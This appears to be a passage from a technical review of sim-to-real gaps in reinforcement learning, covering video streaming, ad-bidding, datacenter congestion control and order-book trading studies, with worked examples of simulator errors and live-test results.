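Changing conditions don't appear to explain it either. In August 2019, Yan and colleagues compared versions of Fugu from February to May with one they retrained every day, and found no significant difference. However, each version had only about four months of viewing time. The team estimates that it takes about two years of viewing time to distinguish two methods that differ by 15%, so this test could have missed quite large differences.

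Pensieve was trained to maximize reward, so it could have exploited simulator errors. Yan and colleagues retrained it in simulation on speeds recorded by Puffer, but its live results hardly changed. The remaining problem may be that replaying recorded speeds can't reproduce how download speed varies with the size of the piece the player requests. The team did not trace Pensieve's simulated reward to any false response from the simulator, so the evidence supports an ordinary loss of performance more than an exploit.

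A similar method succeeded at Facebook. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Mao, Chen and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook's video service. They then approximated the policy's neural network with a linear formula that engineers could check. In simulation, the approximation made stalling 0.8% worse on average.

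A week-long test compared the formula with Facebook's existing method in over 30 million viewing sessions. With the formula, the amount of data per second of video was 1.6% higher and stalls were 0.4% lower. On slow connections, the improvements were 5.9% and 2.4%. The overall change in stalls could have been due to chance, according to Yan and colleagues, but the data rate was clearly higher every day.

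Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't fully match real playback. In the live trial, the policy still beat a carefully tuned rival, but the trial doesn't show how far the simulator overstated the gain. Training on recordings from the service where the policy would run may have helped, but retraining Pensieve on Puffer's recordings did not, so this can't fully explain the result.

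### Advertising auctions

*Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) reports results for ten ad-bidding policies, both from a simulator built from Alibaba's auction records and from live randomised tests.

| Policy | Simulated score | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | −2.5% |
| 2 | 0.873 | +3.1% |
| 3 | 0.866 | −3.2% |
| 4 | 0.866 | +1.2% |
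| 5 | 0.859 | +4.3% |
| 6 | 0.856 | +4.3% |
| 7 | 0.854 | +4.4% |
| 8 | 0.843 | −1.5% |
| 9 | 0.843 | +3.6% |
| 10 | 0.811 | +3.8% |

The policy ranked first in the simulator lost value live, while the one ranked last did well. The rank correlation between simulated and live scores is −0.47, but with only ten policies, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in six. The results therefore don't show that the simulator is worse than choosing at random, but they don't support using it to choose the best policy either. Simulated and live scores are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them is unknown for each policy.

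Mou and colleagues identify two main errors in the simulator. One is that it keeps the market price constant, although rivals' bids can change while the agent learns. The other is a missing stage in the auction. The live system first uses rough estimates to narrow about a million advertisers down to about a hundred, then holds an auction among those with more accurate estimates. If an advertiser's bidding level is a, it wins only if

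a × rough value ≥ first-stage threshold, and
a × accurate value ≥ second-stage price.

The simulator checks only the second condition. Suppose the rough value is 2, the accurate value is 4, and the threshold and price are both 3. A bidding level of 1 wins in the simulator, because 1 × 4 is more than 3. In the live system, 1 × 2 is less than 3, so the advertiser doesn't reach the second stage, which requires a level of at least 1.5. A policy that learned to win such slots with low bids would be exploiting this simulator error.

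The study doesn't show whether policy 1 did this, because the team did not trace its simulated reward to particular auctions. Policies 1 and 7 ranked in opposite orders in the simulator and in live performance, which fits the first section's definition of exploitability if the live difference is real. But changes in the market since the simulator's data were recorded could also have contributed to the reversal.

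Mou and colleagues responded by collecting new data in the live system, with a limit on how much value they were willing to lose. They had proved that, under certain assumptions, changing a bid by ξ at one step lowers the expected total value by at most Lξ, where L is a constant. If the policy experiments for k steps and the acceptable loss is ε, it can change each bid by up to

ξ = ε/(Lk).

This is a slightly stricter version of the team's limit, which also allows for discounting. If L is 2, k is 10 and ε is 5, each bid can move by up to 0.25. In a live test on 1,300 advertisers, the experimental bids won 1.83% less value, which was within the team's 5% limit. Random bids around the existing policy won 3.32% less.

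After three rounds of live data collection and retraining, the new policy won 3.75% more value than one trained in the simulator. The policy trained before these rounds, using only records of the existing policy, had already won 3.20% more. The extra 0.55 percentage points could easily be chance, because gains ranged from −0.53% to 3.01% when the team repeated training with ten random seeds and tested the results live.

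The team also argued that improving the simulator would usually bring little benefit. The previous section described live gains from learned simulators in the later Taobao tests and in Virtual Taobao, which are a reason to doubt this. A simulator can therefore be useful for training even in a market where an older simulator ranked policies badly.

### Congestion control on real hardware

NVIDIA's congestion controller succeeded, but a timing error nearly made it fail. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy trained in simulation to decide how fast each computer in a data centre should send data. The policy had to run on the network card, where a message and its reply take only about 10 microseconds.

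The original neural network was too slow for the card, so the team trained a smaller network and then a set of decision trees that imitated it. The table shows goodput, the share of the link's capacity that carries useful data, when several computers send to one receiver. A flow is a single connection.

| Version | Decision time on the card | Simulated goodput, 64 flows | Real goodput, 16 flows | Real goodput, 64 flows |
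|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 17 µs | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Decision trees | 0.9 µs | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The simulator used a decision time of 2 µs for both the network and the trees, so their simulated scores were the same. On real cards with 64 flows, the network reacted too late and lost about 60,000 packets per flow, while the trees lost fewer than two. The sim-to-real gap was about 0.61 for the network and 0.06 for the trees, although other differences between the simulated and real set-ups may have contributed.

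With 16 flows, the slow network did slightly better, so testing only up to that size would have led to choosing the wrong version. The failure occurred because the simulator did not model latency. It was not a learned exploit, since the policy gained nothing in the simulator by being slow.

Fuhrer and colleagues then tested the trees on a cluster of 64 computers, against two widely used controllers, DCQCN and Swift. When many computers sent data to one receiver, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput, but the trees had much lower latency. When all the computers sent data to each other, the trees beat DCQCN on both. The trees also lost the fewest packets, or tied for the fewest, in every reported test. Swift has no official implementation, so the team wrote its own, which may not perform as well as the original.

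The policy had trained on a network with a single switch, so its success on a larger one is good evidence of transfer. Simulating a data centre also avoids one of the hardest parts of simulating a market, because the operator can put the same controller on every computer. The other agents in the live system can then be copies of the policy, as they were in training. The results don't show how the policy would share a network with different controllers.

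### Training on the live system

MARLIN, another congestion controller, learns on real equipment, which avoids the gap between a training simulator and a real network. In *MARLIN*, Galliera, Morelli and colleagues (2023) built a small network from Wi-Fi access points, switches and a router. They limited its capacity to 250 kilobytes a second and added 100 ms of latency and 3% packet loss to the agent's traffic. The trained policy transferred a file about as well as TCP Cubic, a standard controller.

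Training on a live system is slow because the agent must wait at least one round trip after each action to see its effect. With 100 ms of added latency, a million actions take at least 28 hours. In Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues' *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a game-playing agent trained on physical equipment reached about 49% of human-level performance after 10 million steps. An agent trained in simulation did far worse on the same equipment.

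Real equipment also doesn't guarantee realistic competition. The other traffic on MARLIN's network followed a script whose main part repeated every eight seconds, so a policy could learn that pattern much as it could learn the patterns of a simulator. Galliera and colleagues also left the question of whether MARLIN is fair to other users for later work. Their test shows that training on a real network is possible, but it included no version of MARLIN trained in simulation, so it doesn't measure how much the real network helped.

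### What trading studies mean by the real market

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, report that a policy trained entirely in a learned simulator stayed profitable in the "real market". By this they mean recorded prices and trades for one Hong Kong stock, and the agent sent no orders to an exchange. They trained on data from January to March 2018 and tested on data from April.

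The test also assumes that every trade takes place at the midprice, as the crudest replays do. The spread in the paper's example order book is 0.30. An agent that buys at the midprice and sells after it has risen by 0.10 makes 0.10 per share in the test. If it had to buy at the ask and sell at the bid, it would lose 0.20 per share if the spread stayed the same. The test deducts a fee in proportion to profit, but this doesn't account for the spread. The test also leaves out the agent's market impact, and the team mentions latency as a concern for later work.

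On stretches of about half an hour from four randomly chosen days, the policy earned roughly 10–30% more than the average of two simpler strategies. Wei and colleagues also compared its rewards in the learned simulator with its rewards on recorded data for five days, and considered the transfer acceptable. The comparison is useful evidence that the policy didn't depend entirely on the simulator's price forecasts. But both rewards are based on changes in the midprice, so the comparison can't detect a profit that exists only because trading at the midprice is free.

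None of the other trading experiments in the earlier sections tested a simulator-trained agent with live orders either. They all used recorded data or simulated markets, so their results don't show how much of a simulated profit from order-book trading would remain in a live market. Trading firms may well have measured this, and a public study may exist elsewhere.

A live study could produce useful evidence in much less than 900 days if it measured the market's response to the agent's orders instead of profit. Each time the agent decides to buy, the study could randomly send or withhold the order. The agent chooses its moments the same way in both groups, so the difference in average price change between them estimates the effect of the order.

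Suppose an order raises the price by half a cent on average, and price changes over the next minute have a standard deviation of 5 cents. If the price changes are independent, the difference in average price change between sent and withheld orders reaches three standard errors with 1,800 of each. An agent that makes 1,000 such decisions a day would collect this data in less than four days. The developer could run the same experiment in the simulator and compare the two effects.
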